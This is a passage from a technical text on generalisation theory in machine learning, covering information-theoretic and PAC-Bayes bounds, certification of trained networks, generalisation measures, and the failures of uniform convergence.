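The last term has expected value zero because the player chooses before seeing z_t in each round. Any strategy with a regret bound therefore gives a bound on the expected gap, even if the strategy is never run.

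One strategy is to start with the prior P and, after each round, multiply the probability of each model w by e^(−ηc_t(w)). For losses between 0 and 1, its regret against any distribution Q is at most KL(Q‖P)/η + ηn/8. With the best η, this bound is √(n · KL(Q‖P)/2). Dividing by n gives √(KL(Q‖P)/(2n)), which has the same form as (45).

The lookup table from earlier shows how different the two kinds of regret are. After 100 passes over 1,000 random numbers with coin-toss labels, the learner's regret was 0.005 per round, but its gap was 0.5. In the imagined game, the expected regret against the same table is 0.5 per round. To calculate the bound, let P be a table with a random label for every possible number, and Q the same except that the 1,000 stored labels are fixed. Then KL(Q‖P) = 1,000 · ln 2 ≈ 693, and the bound is √(693/2,000) ≈ 0.59, which is close to the expected regret.

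Ordinary online-to-batch conversion bounds the excess risk of the online learner's own models, and the learner has to compete with the best model in the class. The generalisation game has a single comparator, which may be a model that no online learner could find. But (50) bounds only the gap between training and test loss, so we still have to measure the training loss.

### Accurate learners that reveal their data

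An algorithm can reveal nearly its whole training set and still have a tiny generalisation gap. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) analyses an example much like the sample mean from the section on stability. Suppose each data point has length 1 and 32,000 coordinates of equal size with random signs. The model is the mean of 1,000 training points, and the loss is half the squared distance between the model and a data point.

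That mean contains one thousandth of every training point, so the loss is on average 0.001 lower on a training point than on a new one, which is also the generalisation gap. In a pair of one training point and one new point, the difference in loss varies by only about 0.00025 around that average, so the point with the lower loss is almost always the training point. The CMI is therefore close to its maximum of 1,000 bits, and (46), rescaled for a loss between 0 and 2, gives a bound of about 2.4, compared with 0.004 from stability.

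A different algorithm would not help much. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) uses the same kind of loss and proves that any accurate learner must, on some distribution, reveal an amount of information that grows with the number of parameters d. For a learner with excess risk of order 1/√n, the information is at least of order d/n^3.5, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples and constants of 1, the theorem forces the information bound above the true excess risk of 0.01 only when d exceeds about 10^14, so it matters only for enormous models.

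CMI removes the dependence on d but has a similar problem. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) shows that any learner with excess risk ε on every distribution must have a CMI of order 1/ε² on some distribution. The best learners need only about 1/ε² examples, so their CMI is of order n and (46) stays constant as n grows. The paper also describes an adversary that identifies a constant fraction of the training examples from the model, while rarely mistaking new examples for training ones. Learning well on these problems requires memorising part of the data.

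Adding noise to the final model doesn't fix the bound either. Haghifam and colleagues prove this for gradient descent on a version of the problem that Amir and colleagues used, in which the model moves noticeably away from zero only in the coordinates that no training example marks. Anyone who sees the model can find those coordinates and then identify the training example in each pair, because it marks none of them. But the model stays within a distance of order 1/√n of the origin, so its true generalisation gap is also of that order. Noise small enough to preserve the loss leaves those coordinates visible, and noise large enough to hide them changes the loss by a constant. The standard PAC-Bayes bound is vacuous on the same problem.

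Yueksel's theorem concerns a smaller quantity, the information in the differences between the two losses in each pair. For a class of problems that includes logistic regression with a squared penalty, even this information must be of order n bits on some distribution if the algorithm is accurate, although the true generalisation gap is at most of order 1/√n.

| Result | Learners covered | Information forced | Number of parameters |
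|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent, with or without added noise | CMI of order n, unless the noise spoils the loss | Exponential in n |
| Livni | Every accurate learner | At least of order d/n^3.5 at the best rate | Any d |
| Attias and colleagues | Every accurate learner | CMI of order n at the best sample size | About n² log n |
| Yueksel | Every accurate learner with parameters in the unit ball | Order n bits in the loss differences | Proportional to n |

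The constants in Yueksel's theorem are far apart. In one simple case, the proven minimum is about 0.0004 bits per example, or 4 bits for 10,000 examples. The true figure can be close to one bit per example, as it is for the sample mean.

These bounds fail because their information term measures whether we can tell the two examples in a pair apart, while the gap depends on how much their losses differ. For the sample mean, we can almost certainly tell them apart, but their losses differ by only 0.001. Yueksel shows that rescaling the bound by the typical size of the loss differences, instead of their possible range, gives the right order on average over a range of distributions. But the typical size gives an equally good bound without the information term.

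### Certifying a trained network

Certifying a model means proving that its error rate on new data is below some figure. A held-out set does this well. With 10,000 held-out examples, the margin is about 0.014 at 95% confidence, as in the section on extra passes. A certificate from the training set alone would let those examples be used for training, but it has to be nearly as tight to be worth having.

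The most direct approach is to compress the network. If B bits are enough to write down the trained network in a code chosen before training, it is one of at most 2^B possible networks. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them shows that with probability at least 1 − δ,

F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ) ≤ √((B · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).   (51)

This is a PAC-Bayes bound in which the prior gives every code the same probability. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 training examples, the margin is about 15, which is vacuous. To get a margin of 0.1, the network's description could be at most about 1,440 bits (180 bytes) long.

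Most non-vacuous bounds for image networks apply to a modified network, not the one that SGD produced. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, note that these bounds cover a compressed network, a network with random noise in its weights, or one that researchers have optimised further to improve the bound. Such a bound is useful to an engineer who is willing to use the modified network.

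Large language models can have far more training data per parameter. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 4 bits each and was trained in one pass over 15 trillion tokens. If the tokens were independent, the margin on its error rate in predicting the next token would be 0.027. But tokens in the same document depend on one another. If we instead treat each document of 1,000 tokens as one independent example, there are only 15 billion examples, and the margin is 0.86.

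Published bounds for language models are also loose. The non-vacuous 2026 bound for GPT-2 Small mentioned at the beginning corresponds to choosing between about 29,000 equally likely tokens. Random guessing corresponds to about 50,000, and the model's actual loss to 165.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) also prove a limit on the accuracy of bounds that use only the training set and the trained model. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. If this number is at least twice the number of training examples, every such estimate of the population risk is off by at least about 1/8 for some combinations of algorithm and distribution. Gastpar and colleagues show that this happens for a large share of the combinations, not just one contrived case.

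Knowing the algorithm doesn't remove the difficulty if the algorithm learns well. Suppose each input has 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if a certain subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. An algorithm has 50 training examples and considers only subsets of the first 50 bits. To find the subset, it solves 50 equations in 50 unknowns, and if the equations are independent, exactly one subset fits, whatever the labels are. If the true rule uses only the first 50 bits, the algorithm finds it and makes no mistakes. If the true rule also uses later bits, the algorithm still fits the training set perfectly but is wrong on half of all new inputs. The training set is equally likely under both rules, so any estimate of the error rate must be off by at least 1/4 in one of the two cases.

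We could usually detect the wrong rule quickly by testing it on held-out examples. Without them, we need an assumption about the data. Gastpar and colleagues therefore suggest looking for bounds that apply to particular combinations of algorithm and distribution. Their theorems don't rule out tight bounds for networks trained on photographs, since photographs are far from an arbitrary distribution.

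### Ranking networks

Even a vacuous bound can help to choose between networks. If two networks have error rates of 5% and 8% and bounds of 3 and 5, the bounds guarantee nothing about either error rate, but they rank the networks correctly.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large test of this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and compared over 40 measures, some from theoretical bounds and others from earlier experiments. They checked whether each measure ranked pairs of networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps, and averaged the results. Measures of how sharply the training loss rises around the trained weights were among the more promising. Many others failed. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points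 out that many quantities from generalisation bounds were negatively correlated with generalisation. With such a bound, choosing the network with the smallest value would be worse than choosing at random.

An average over many pairs can hide such failures. Suppose 80 pairs of networks differ in batch size and 20 in depth. A measure that orders all the batch-size pairs correctly and all the depth pairs wrongly is right 80% of the time but useless for choosing a depth. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticises the averaging for this reason and proposes judging a measure by its worst result across a family of settings. This is a reasonable standard for a theory meant to hold in all of them, but an engineer who changes only the batch size may care more about the results for batch size.

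A measure may also rank networks well without causing good generalisation. Jiang and colleagues varied the training settings in a controlled way to look for causal relationships, but a setting such as the step size affects many properties of a network at once.

### Explaining why training works

Gastpar and colleagues distinguish a bound from a held-out test, which measures one model's performance but gives little insight into why it does well. A good theory should predict performance under many conditions and help in designing new methods. Nagarajan and Kolter list what this would require for deep networks. The bound should:

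- be small, and ideally non-vacuous;
- change with the width and depth of the network as the actual gap does;
- apply to the network that SGD finds, without modification;
- rise as the share of random labels rises; and
- fall as the training set grows, at the same rate as the actual gap.

In 2019 no known bound met all of these conditions. Nagarajan and Kolter tested the last condition by training networks with five layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits. They used a batch size of 1 and stopped training when the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a wide margin. As the number of training examples n increased, the test error fell like 1/n^0.43, but two well-known bounds grew like n^0.68. Ten times as much data therefore reduced the error to about 37% of its previous value and made the bounds almost five times larger. The bounds contain the distance of the weights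 from their starting point and the product of the layers' largest stretching factors, and both quantities grew with n. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then showed that the problem can lie in uniform convergence itself, which requires training loss and population risk to be close for every model in a class. The usual remedy for a vacuous bound is to shrink the class. They shrank it as far as possible, to the models that the algorithm would actually output, all with a test error of at most ε. On their examples, which include a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, uniform convergence still can't guarantee a gap smaller than about 1 − ε.

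A small linear example shows how this can happen. Each input has one useful coordinate, equal to 0.0224 times the label (1 or −1), and 100,000 random noise coordinates with a combined length of 1. After one gradient step from zero on 1,000 examples, the weights are proportional to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. On a new example, the useful coordinate contributes 0.5 towards the right answer and the noise adds or subtracts about 0.1, so the classifier is almost always right.

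Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set gives another set that is just as likely to be drawn. On each of its examples, the useful coordinate still contributes 0.5, but the noise now contributes about −1, because the weights contain the original noise. The classifier gets all 1,000 examples wrong. So for almost any training set, the shrunken class includes a classifier that does well on new data but gets every example in that set wrong. Uniform convergence has to cover this classifier too, even though the algorithm would never output it after training on that set.

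Nagarajan and Kolter extend the conclusion to PAC-Bayes bounds on their examples. They add that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Uniform convergence fails for a different reason in Feldman's construction, which was used in the worst-case examples for repeated passes. There, some models that fit the training set do perform badly on new data.

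Some recent theorems start from the training algorithm and derive both a low training loss and a low test loss. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a network with h layers trained on n examples, the excess risk of gradient descent is at most of order h⁶/(nγ²), up to logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how cleanly a linear classifier could separate the classes if its inputs were the network's derivatives at the initial weights. Earlier bounds of order 1/n for deep networks grew exponentially with depth and required smooth activation functions.

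With γ = 0.1 and 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.13 for two layers and 1.5 for three, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem also requires a width of order h^16/γ^8, which is more than six trillion units for two layers. In networks this wide, the weights stay close to their initial values. The theorem explains why training works in that case, but ordinary networks are far narrower, and their weights generally move much further.
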